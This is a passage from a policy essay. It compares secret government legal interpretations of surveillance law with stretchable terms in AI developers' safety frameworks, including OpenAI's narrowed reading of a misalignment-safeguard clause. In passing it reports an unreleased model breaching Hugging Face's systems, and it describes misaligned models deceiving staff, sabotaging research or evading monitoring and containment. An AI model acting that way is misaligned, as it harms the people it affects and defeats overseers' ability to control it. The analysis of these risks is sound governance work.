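*Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (Goldsmith, 2004) replaced Yoo's argument with one based mainly on the resolution Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks, which authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Goldsmith and Philbin read "force" to include intercepting the enemy's communications, as armies have long done in wartime, and concluded that Congress had expressly approved such surveillance.

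The 108-page opinion, dated May 6, 2004, is far more careful than its predecessor. It covers all the activities then under way and tests each against the relevant laws. But its central reading is also strained. Congress did not mention surveillance in the resolution, and when it amended FISA a few weeks later in the Patriot Act, it did not exempt this program. Goldsmith also did not entirely abandon the claim that a president can override the statute. According to a summary by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he concluded that FISA would be unconstitutional if it interfered with the president's powers as commander in chief.

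Comey had allowed the review a lower standard than usual. emptywheel's *OLC Lowers Its Standards for Retroactive Legal Reviews* quotes his explanation from a fuller inspector general's report. If the government is considering a new action, OLC should give its "best view of the law". If the action is already under way, OLC need only ask whether reasonable legal arguments support continuing it. Stopping an antiterrorism program over a debatable legal point could be dangerous, but the lower standard rewards an agency for acting first. Yoo's unreviewed opinion had helped keep Stellar Wind going, and the program was then easier to justify because it was already running.

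Much of Goldsmith's reasoning became public in a Justice Department white paper after the *New York Times* exposed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. The opinion remained active after the program ended. In 2014, according to emptywheel (2014), OLC's acting head, Caroline Krass, conceded this to Senator Wyden, although she suggested that the government was not relying on it.

### The office's rules for itself

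OLC already had a custom of rigorous peer review when Yoo wrote his opinion. Bradbury put the office's working methods in writing in a May 2005 memorandum, and David Barron, then its acting head, revised them in another in July 2010. Under these guidelines, OLC asks the agency seeking advice to provide its own legal analysis and usually consults other agencies with a stake in the answer. A second deputy reviews each draft. OLC's lawyers should give their best understanding of the law even when it frustrates the administration's plans, and should not lightly depart from earlier opinions. Barron's version also includes a presumption that OLC will publish its significant opinions promptly unless there is a reason not to, such as classification.

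These rules would have caught the faults in Yoo's opinion, but nobody outside the executive branch can enforce them. Bradbury signed the 2005 guidelines on May 16, six days after he signed secret opinions approving waterboarding and other harsh CIA interrogation methods. Secrecy also makes the rules harder to follow. Goldsmith later wrote that before he arrived, even the NSA's own lawyers could not see OLC's analysis of what their agency was doing, so they could not correct it.

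Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, blames the office's structure. In *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010), he argued that OLC's leaders are political appointees who share the president's outlook, serve one client and hear no opposing argument. Yet their opinions look like a court's, which he said makes claims of presidential power seem better grounded in law than they are. He proposed replacing OLC's role with a tribunal of nine judges serving staggered twelve-year terms, which could rule on the executive's legal claims early in a dispute.

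Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked in OLC, replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2011 that Ackerman had mistaken a few notorious failures for the norm. Morrison argued that OLC does tell presidents no, and must, because an opinion from an office that approved everything would reassure nobody. In an earlier study of its published opinions, he had found that OLC seldom overruled itself, even when a new president might have preferred a different answer. Goldsmith draws on his own experience to defend OLC. He regards it as something between a court and a private lawyer, constrained by professional norms, and he withdrew one of its most infamous interrogation opinions himself.

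Stellar Wind offers evidence for both sides. OLC's lawyers found the errors and stood by their conclusions at real risk to their careers, much as Morrison and Goldsmith would predict, but only after Yoo had left and the White House had agreed to give other lawyers access. Morrison's evidence on precedent is also incomplete, because OLC chooses which opinions to publish and the secret ones may be weaker. In 2011 President Obama rejected OLC's view that the air campaign in Libya counted as "hostilities" under the law limiting undeclared wars. He followed other government lawyers who disagreed, and the bombing continued. An officer who interprets a safety framework for an AI company similarly works for the people whose plans that interpretation may block.

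### Why suing for the opinions rarely works

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but agencies may withhold classified material and internal documents that a legal privilege protects. One privilege covers advice that officials consider before making a decision, but not an agency's "working law", meaning the rules it applies. Cases about OLC opinions therefore tend to depend on whether an opinion is advice or working law.

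The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued to obtain a 2010 opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the FBI. Privacy SOS quotes EFF lawyer Mark Rumold describing the opinion as letting the government get private call records in some circumstances without legal process or an emergency. In January 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the FBI could keep the opinion secret. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Elec. Frontier Found. v. DOJ* (2014), the court reasoned that the opinion was advice "for consideration by officials of the FBI" and that the FBI had not adopted it as its own policy. The privilege protecting such advice therefore still applied, and the judges did not need to decide whether the opinion's contents were properly classified. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

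The ruling relies on a real distinction between OLC's advice on what an agency may lawfully do and the agency's decision whether to do it. But the executive branch treats the legal question as settled once OLC has answered it, and that answer is what a citizen would want to read. Just Security's *OLC Memos and FOIA* warned that the court's logic might shield nearly every unpublished OLC opinion, however harmless its subject.

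Lawsuits seeking OLC opinions have been more successful when officials had publicly cited OLC's advice to defend a program. In 2014, a federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of an opinion on killing a US citizen abroad with a drone, largely because the government had already disclosed much of the legal reasoning. Requests can also lead OLC to release old opinions in stages. It released Yoo's opinion in 2011 with all but a few snippets blacked out, then a much fuller version in May 2018, more than sixteen years after he wrote it.

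### The boat strike memo

The most prominent recent dispute over a secret OLC opinion concerns military force rather than surveillance. On September 2, 2025, the US military began killing people on boats in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs. OLC issued its opinion on the strikes three days later. ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* cites media reports that OLC claimed in the opinion to protect the people involved from future prosecution. Members of Congress have been able to read it since mid-November 2025, but the government has refused to publish it.

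The ACLU and two other groups sued. In July, the Department of Justice (2026) argued that legal advice was "only one of many inputs" into a decision to use force, much as the government had argued in the EFF case. Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal trial court in New York, disagreed on September 30. Engelmayer (2026) later summarized the ruling in *Opinion & Order*, explaining that the government had treated the memo as its effective law on the strikes. The memo was therefore working law, and the ordinary privileges for internal deliberation and legal advice did not protect it.

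The government might still be able to keep the entire memo from the public. Engelmayer held that a separate privilege, which covers communications that help a president make decisions, could protect all of it unless the government had circulated it beyond the president's close advisers for other purposes. He ordered a confidential list of everyone who had seen it. The Defense Department had said it showed the memo only to people with a need to know, but according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026), the judge wrote that a commander's need to know the limits of his authority "does not make him a presidential adviser".

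The government asked Judge Engelmayer to withdraw the order. It argued that sharing the memo within the executive branch could never waive the privilege, and that giving a judge the list would violate the separation of powers. On October 27 Engelmayer called both arguments "baseless". By then the government had given him the memo to read in private, but it was still not public.

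## What changed once secret surveillance rulings had to be published?

In the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records and tried to prevent another secret reading of the law. The act required the government to publish the FISC's important rulings and provided outside lawyers for the court to hear from. The government has since published many rulings, usually late. In November 2026 it was still withholding one that was directly relevant to a vote in Congress.

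### A tighter term and a duty to publish

Congress kept the word "relevant" in Section 215 but also required the government to base each request on a "specific selection term", which the Act defined as something that specifically identifies a person, account, address, personal device or the like. The term also had to limit the request as far as was reasonably practicable. Under the Act, a phone company's name did not qualify by itself unless the company was under investigation, and neither did a city, a state or an area code. The government could therefore no longer demand all of Verizon's call records, however relevant it thought them.

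"Reasonably practicable" is still open to interpretation, but a judge can check a request against the specific exclusions listed. Even a precise term can bring in a great deal of data. In 2017, the NSA had 40 targets under a new phone records system that allowed two hops from each approved term, and it received about 534 million call records, counting duplicates. It shut the system down in 2019, after companies had sent it records it was not entitled to. The business records power expired in March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun. In an April 13 letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) said the executive branch had used a loophole to more than quadruple its collection under the expired power in a year.

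Congress added the outside lawyers because the court usually heard only the government. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) quotes President Obama's summary of the concern, which was that a judge who hears only one side may tilt "too far in favor of security". Under the Act, the court must keep a list of at least five outside advisers. It must appoint one when it thinks an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The adviser has no client and no right to appeal.

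Before 2015, no statute required the rulings of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to be made public. FAS's *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions* records that John Bates, a judge on the court, had acknowledged several "legally significant decisions that remain classified". The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* now requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to review every FISC decision, order or opinion that includes "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". The director must then publish each one as fully as practicable, but may black out parts.

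The director may also withhold a whole opinion to protect national security or properly classified sources and methods. The attorney general must then write an unclassified summary of the court's interpretation, which the director must publish. The public should therefore learn roughly what the law now means even when the facts stay secret. In 2024 Congress added a time limit of 180 days from the start of the review.

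### What the government published

Most of the important rulings since 2015 have concerned Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It lets agencies collect the emails, texts and calls of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. The FISC approves the program's general rules once a year. The collected data includes Americans' communications with the targets, and the FBI can search it for those Americans without a warrant. According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, the FBI did so more than 7,000 times in 2025, 35 percent more than the year before.

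| FISC opinion | Subject | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Judge accepts the FBI's search rules over an outside adviser's objections | April 2016 | 5 months |
| April 2017 | Improper NSA searches; NSA stops collecting messages that only mention a target | May 2017 | 2 weeks |
| October 2018 | Judge rejects the FBI's search rules, partly on outside advisers' arguments | October 2019 | 12 months |
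| April 2022 | FBI searches for protesters and campaign donors | May 2023 | 13 months |
| April 2023 | FBI searches for a US senator and a state judge; better compliance overall | July 2023 | 3 months |

The 2018 ruling is good evidence that the outside advisers made a difference, because opposing arguments helped change the result. Publication also let the public read about abuses of Section 702 that Wyden and other critics cite, such as searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, political donors and a state judge who had complained about the police. In 2024 Congress tightened the rules for FBI searches. But the 2022 opinion stayed secret for more than a year, which delayed public debate over what it described. Both quick releases came in years when the government was asking Congress to renew the law. Five opinions are too few to prove that officials timed releases to suit themselves, though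 the law gave them no deadline until 2024.

Redaction can also remove the fact that readers most need. In 2022 the FISC ruled that a company was not an "electronic communication service provider", the kind of business that must help with Section 702 collection, and an appeals court agreed the following year. The government published the rulings with the type of company blacked out. Congress responded in 2024 by widening the definition, and the *New York Times* reported that the dispute had been about a data center. In his April letter Wyden warned that the new wording could reach anyone with access to a cable box or a Wi-Fi router. The Biden administration had promised to use the new definition only in a narrow set of circumstances, which it described in secret. The secret reading was therefore narrower than the public text, and as Wyden pointed out, a later administration is free to drop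 it.

Many older rulings became public only because EFF sued. It obtained more than 70 of them, although the government maintained that the 2015 Act did not require it to release opinions from before the Act. A court let the government withhold six others in full, accepting that disclosing even a single word would endanger national security. The intelligence director's office later released all six. Some of their contents may have become harmless over time, but it is hard to believe that none of the text could have been released earlier.

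The same court decided that EFF could not rely on the 2015 duty to publish in a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, according to *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*. If other courts agree, people outside the government will have no obvious way to enforce it.

### The ruling on filtering tools

On March 17, 2026, the FISC renewed Section 702 collection for a year in an opinion that is still classified. The judge objected to tools that the FBI, NSA and other agencies use to go through the raw data, according to The Washington Times (2026).

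Since 2024, FBI staff have needed approval and a written reason to search the database for an American. A filter can let them avoid these requirements. For example, an agent can open all of a foreign businessman's messages, then narrow the display to those he exchanged with one woman in Ohio, and so read her messages without entering her name as a new search. The Justice Department shut down one FBI filter in 2024, but the Brennan Center, citing press reports, wrote that the FBI later used a similar one, this time seemingly with the department's approval. The NSA and CIA reportedly had such tools as well.

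The dispute is apparently about what counts as a search. If officials decided that filtering was not searching, they secretly interpreted an ordinary word in a way that avoided the rules Congress had attached to it. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened or whether staff broke the rules. The two public descriptions of the ruling differ greatly. According to the administration, the court thought the government's approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". Wyden (2026) told the Senate on April 30 that the court had found "serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights".

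Section 702 was about to expire that day, and Wyden proposed extending it for three weeks if the government declassified the ruling. Senate leaders wanted 45 days and needed every senator's consent to move quickly. Wyden consented in return for a letter in which Tom Cotton, the Intelligence Committee's chairman, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, told the administration that they "expect" publication within 15 days. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) described a deal that "would guarantee" declassification. The letter had no legal force, and on June 3 Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the administration had refused to comply.

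The law then lapsed on June 12 for the first time in its history, and secrecy was only one cause. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a failed House vote and a separate quarrel over who should run the intelligence agencies. Cotton also blocked a five-week extension with transparency conditions, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing* (2026). Days later, President Trump made his support for renewal conditional on an unrelated voting bill, according to *Trump won’t back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too* (Viviani, 2026).

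The surveillance continued after the lapse. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the law allows collection to continue for as long as the court's yearly approval lasts, and that companies must still hand over data. The current approval runs to March 2027. The Electronic Privacy Information Center calls the March order, which the public cannot read, the only legal document allowing the program to continue.

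*Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) puts the deadline for release at September 13, 180 days after the ruling. Officials could argue that the 180 days run from the start of their review, which may have begun later, but even that period would have ended by late October. That is 180 days after the Cotton and Warner letter, which described the review as already under way and is reprinted in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. EPIC sued for the opinion on November 24.

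The government's best reason for withholding the opinion is the statutory one, protecting sources and methods. A ruling about filters may well reveal how analysts sort intercepted messages, and a target could learn from it. That would justify blacking out technical passages, but probably not the court's view of what counts as a search. If the director considers the entire opinion too sensitive, the director can use the waiver, which comes with a public summary. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law, which suggests that it has not used the waiver.

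Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by November 18. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress began (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the program, wanted a vote soon because he expected "a very different 702" if Congress waited until 2027.

### A second secret reading

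Some news reports have confused the March ruling with a separate dispute. In his April 13 letter, Wyden also wrote that "multiple administrations have relied on a secret legal interpretation" of Section 702 that directly affects Americans' privacy. Three days later, in the Senate speech *FISA* (Wyden, 2026), he added that the Director of National Intelligence had turned down his request to make the interpretation public. Sources told Mother Jones that this warning concerns "a different classified opinion".

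The public does not know which words the interpretation concerns or who wrote it, and whether the 2015 duty to publish applies depends on who wrote it. The duty covers a recent FISC opinion if it is significant, but the government denies that it covers FISC opinions from before the Act. The duty does not cover opinions by OLC or an agency's own lawyers.

Goitein told Mother Jones that Wyden "does not cry wolf" and that his 2011 warnings about the Patriot Act had proved right. That record makes it likely that the secret reading exists and would surprise people. It is weaker evidence that the reading is legally wrong, because a surprising interpretation can still be defensible and nobody can debate this one in public.

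### Readings the duty does not reach

The OLC opinions behind Stellar Wind would have stayed secret under the 2015 Act, because it covers only documents the FISC issues. An agency's view that filtering is not searching would also stay secret until a judge ruled on it. Even Judge Howard's unexplained 2006 order on phone records might have stayed secret, since the government could have argued that it contained no significant interpretation to publish. An outside adviser's objections now make an unexplained order less likely, but the court appoints an adviser only if it recognizes the question as novel or significant. A rule for AI developers that covered only formal determinations would similarly leave their informal interpretations unpublished.

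The section of the U.S. Code that requires publication does not define "significant." The director of national intelligence decides which rulings qualify, in consultation with the attorney general, and both belong to the government whose conduct is in question. If they regard a ruling as a routine extension of an earlier one, they can keep it secret without a waiver or a summary. The government must separately send significant rulings to the intelligence and judiciary committees within 45 days, so some members of Congress can notice what is missing from the public record, but, like Senator Ron Wyden, they cannot publicly disclose what the classified rulings say.

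The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor. Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971, and the Supreme Court held the next year that he could not be prosecuted for it. But the Senate can discipline its own members. The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* reports that Senator Tom Cotton accused Senator Ron Wyden of "distorting highly classified material in public" and warned that there would one day be "some consequences". Senate rules leave the decision to disclose a secret to the Intelligence Committee, or to the full Senate if the president objects, rather than to any one senator.

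Wyden has instead left classified letters in secure rooms for members and cleared staff, hinted in public at what they contain, and used the Senate's need for his consent as leverage. These methods won him a letter to the administration but neither of the two documents. Still, Section 702 lapsed in 2026, whereas Congress had easily renewed Section 215 after his warnings in 2011. Distrust of the Trump administration explains much of the difference. The rulings published since 2015 probably contributed too, because they let members without access to the new opinion read about earlier abuses of the same law.

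## Which words in AI safety frameworks can stretch, and how far?

Safety frameworks contain few explicit exclusions like the ones Congress attached to "relevant" in 2015. Most of their important words describe how much a model helps, how good the evidence is, or who decides. A company can read these words strictly or loosely without misquoting its own policy.

The frameworks change often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI was still using the thresholds from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework when it released its Astra model in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had begun rewriting the document by August. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 in December 2025.

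The terms that can stretch in these documents fall into four kinds: degree, proof, comparison and discretion. In the table, a narrow reading of a term covers fewer things than a broad one.

| Kind | Words | Source | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Which leaves the developer freer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | "significantly help" | Anthropic | The model turns likely failures into likely successes | The model gives any clear gain over the internet alone | Narrow |
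| Proof | "strong argument" | Anthropic | Outside experts have tried to refute the argument and failed | The company's own experts find the argument convincing | Broad |
| Comparison | "unlimited access" to 2021 tools | OpenAI | The same people use those tools for the same number of days | The same people use those tools for as long as they like | Broad |
| Discretion | "in the judgment of" | Anthropic | The named people must apply the stated test | The named people's conclusion settles the matter | Broad |

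### How much help is significant

Most capability thresholds depend on words of degree, such as "significantly" in Anthropic's weapons threshold and "meaningful" in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's wording looks more scientific, but it gives no minimum figure. As quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model reaches the first weapons threshold if its help to people with low to medium resources results in additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so any increase would count if the threshold were taken literally, though Google DeepMind presumably has some minimum in mind.

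OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much of the work a model does by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the threshold "pretty vague" and objects that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. The wording partly answers this objection, because a model qualifies if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, "including by" automating them against "reasonably hardened targets". "Including" suggests that automation is only one way to qualify, so on a broad reading a model that greatly multiplied each hacker's output would also reach the threshold. On a narrow reading, that model would not qualify as long as a person still had to direct each attack.

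Anthropic's 2025 tests of two Claude models show how fine these distinctions can be. Volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others using Claude as well. Anthropic reported the results in its system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Plans written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about twice as good as those written without it, and Anthropic placed the model below its threshold. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 were about 2.5 times as good, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

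Suppose the volunteers with only the internet averaged 25 points out of 100. Twice as good would be 50, and 2.5 times as good would be 62.5. In a group of ten, two volunteers scoring 92.5 instead of 30 would account for the difference between those two averages. A reader can't tell from the word "significantly" whether the threshold is 40, 50 or 80 points. If a company took it to mean a fivefold improvement, no model could cross the threshold on this test, because five times 25 is more than the maximum score.

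Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so doubt was enough to justify stronger protections. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without determining that the model had crossed the threshold, so it did not have to settle what "significantly" meant.

Both models are long out of date. Anthropic now plans to keep or improve those protections, so applying them no longer depends on whether a model helps novices. Its next threshold concerns novel weapons and is worded more precisely in places. A model reaches it if it can replace one of a "small number" of world-leading specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number. The policy also describes the team, which might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading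 programs. These details leave less room for argument than "significantly" does, even though Anthropic offers them only as examples.

### What counts as proof

Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard itself for known weapons but does not guarantee it. The policy does not specify who must judge whether the argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

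The burden of proof can matter more than the amount of evidence. Doubt leads to more safeguards if a developer must add them unless it can rule out a danger, but to fewer if it must add them only after establishing the danger. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its automated-research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

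In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", its highest threshold for cyberattacks. It added stricter security controls without waiting for proof. But under its framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls.

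Two readings could justify continuing the rest. The duty to halt might begin only when OpenAI determines that a model has reached the threshold, a determination it made in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. Or the duty might require OpenAI only to *specify* adequate controls, so that writing new requirements could end it. A stricter reader would reply that a model that may be Critical should be treated as Critical until OpenAI knows otherwise, and that a standard is of little use until someone has met it.

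OpenAI was open about what it did but did not mention the halt clause in either announcement, so outsiders cannot tell which reading it relied on, if any. Astra is therefore at most a partial case of a secret reading. The company also described a separate two-week pause in some training, after another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it held back its largest training run until August 28.

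OpenAI chose a reading of the Critical threshold that restricted the company. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks given only a goal. The expert tests that OpenAI described involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI could have argued that two systems were not "many", but it determined that Astra had reached the threshold.

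The framework then required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters, monitoring and limits on who gets the most advanced abilities, and it judged that these layers together were sufficient. It released the model on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). That decision may well have been sound, but the framework contains no number that an outsider could use to check it.

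### Compared with what?

OpenAI's weapons threshold uses "unlimited access" to 2021 tools as its baseline. The comparison is fairly clear if that means free use of every database for the length of the test. But if it also means unlimited time, a novice without the model could study for years, and even a very capable model might seem to add little.

Fixing the baseline date does keep small increases from adding up unnoticed. Suppose that novices score 25 points with 2021 tools, and that three companies in turn release models that each add 10 points. Each model makes a small difference compared with the one before it, but the third brings the score to 55, more than double the 2021 level. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a fixed date, comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

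Anthropic allows the other kind of comparison when it decides whether to go ahead with a model. In what it calls "marginal risk analysis", it can argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems already pose. If Anthropic finds the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on such an argument, it must explain in its published Risk Report how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a "major role", the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. These are real restrictions, although Anthropic decides when a role is major.

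### Whose judgment?

Some clauses specify who decides whether their conditions are met. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a Risk Report covers its most capable class of models and the public version is "significantly redacted". This means that the public version omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" and without which a reader could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions. But the definition applies only if the report meets it "in the judgment of" the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust.

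If the named people must apply the stated test honestly, a critic can argue that they applied it wrongly, but if their conclusion settles the matter, the hypothetical outside researcher has no practical role. The word "or" helps the critic because it suggests that any one of the four can trigger a review even if the others disagree. The Trust can also request a review whether or not the report meets the test.

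The verb "may" gives a company even more discretion. If Anthropic substantiates an employee's report of noncompliance that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board. It "may" tell the public, so it would still comply with its policy if it never did.

### The same shape as "relevant"

The phrase "relevant to an authorized investigation" in Section 215 requires a connection between records and an investigation but does not specify how close it must be. Similarly, "significantly help" leaves open how much a model must contribute to a weapon, and "sufficiently minimize" leaves open how far safeguards must reduce a risk. The ordinary meanings of these words do not settle those thresholds. Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", much as Judge Eagan did with "relevant".

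The government widened "relevant" partly by judging the archive of phone records as a whole instead of record by record. An AI developer could do the reverse and consider one user at a time. If a model raises each user's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year from one in a billion to two in a billion, the danger from any single user is still negligible. With 100 million users, though, the expected rate rises from one catastrophe every ten years to one every five. Whether users have become "significantly more likely" to cause harm depends on whether one looks at the tiny individual chance or the doubling.

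A broad reading of "relevance" in Section 215 caused trouble because it enlarged the government's power. With a capability threshold, however, the risk is a narrow reading, because the threshold imposes a duty on the developer and reading it narrowly leaves the developer freer to release. Safeguard requirements are again at risk of being read broadly, since a company can release sooner if it accepts more measures as sufficient.

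Even a demand for strong evidence can loosen a commitment. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. The stricter Anthropic is about what counts as clear, the less often the promise applies. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its best judgment.

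### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to. The researchers, from SaferAI, adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, giving supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

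Among the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk, the part that covers thresholds. Copying the clearest rival would therefore not make a company's thresholds precise. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

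Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers warned could let standards weaken across the industry. They concluded that vague commitments made it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

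The scores cover much more than wording, so a company can lose points for having no risk officer or internal audit even if its thresholds are clear. The criteria build on a scheme that one of the study's authors had proposed, and they apply the standards of industries with decades of practice to a very young field. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that a company's documents may not reflect what it does. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the top score went to a version no longer in force. Its finding about vagueness rests less on the percentages than on the quoted phrases, which anyone can check.

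### The case for loose words

Companies defend flexible wording on the reasonable ground that precise rules become outdated. Anthropic's first policy required testers to devote 1 percent of computing power to drawing out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous level. Anthropic later found it could not reliably measure such a buffer. In October 2024 it replaced both figures with general requirements and stopped using tests fixed in advance, saying such tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. It now considers specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the science of assessing these risks is young.

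Astra, for example, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. If OpenAI's framework had set the Critical threshold at a certain ExploitBench score, that threshold would have depended on a test OpenAI no longer fully trusted.

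This defense works better for tests than for thresholds. A company can replace an outdated test and still say how much improvement in novices' success it would call significant, even if the figures are provisional. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, defending the 2026 rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the company had always been able to revise its policy. A precise rule could therefore still have been changed. Anthropic would have had to publish an amendment to loosen it, whereas a company can loosen its reading of "significantly" in an internal memo.

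Some companies already use more definite terms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Numbers do not remove all ambiguity. Anthropic put a figure on its automated-research threshold and still had to clarify the wording twice in 2026, but it published both clarifications, so readers could compare the old wording with the new.

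## Did OpenAI narrow its own safeguard rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex?

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that can work through long tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For models at that level, the Preparedness Framework requires several protections, including one against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions when staff use it internally. On the day of release, OpenAI said this protection was necessary only if the model could also act alone for long periods. The clause requiring it contains no such condition, so OpenAI's reading is narrower than the text, although other parts of the framework give that reading some support.

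### The clause and the note

A table in the framework lists the capability thresholds for each dangerous ability, the risks of reaching them and the safeguards OpenAI will require. Under one item for High cybersecurity, "large-scale internal deployment" requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which Appendix C.2 describes. A misaligned model pursues something its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

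OpenAI mentioned long-range autonomy in the neighboring column, which described two risks. A model at this level could help attackers carry out many more cyberattacks. A model that could get past OpenAI's own monitoring and containment could also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to cause severe harm such as a major cyberattack.

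In a short note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the clause's wording was "ambiguous", and that readers might think the safeguards applied regardless of a model's autonomy. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

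The reading mattered because OpenAI's existing monitoring would not, by the company's own account, be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, in which OpenAI must show that its protections are sufficient. OpenAI had begun monitoring its staff's use of Codex five months earlier, but the monitoring was not in real time, so it could not stop a harmful action.

### The allegation and the reply

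Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The group argued that OpenAI's High rating for the model triggered the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group thought that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

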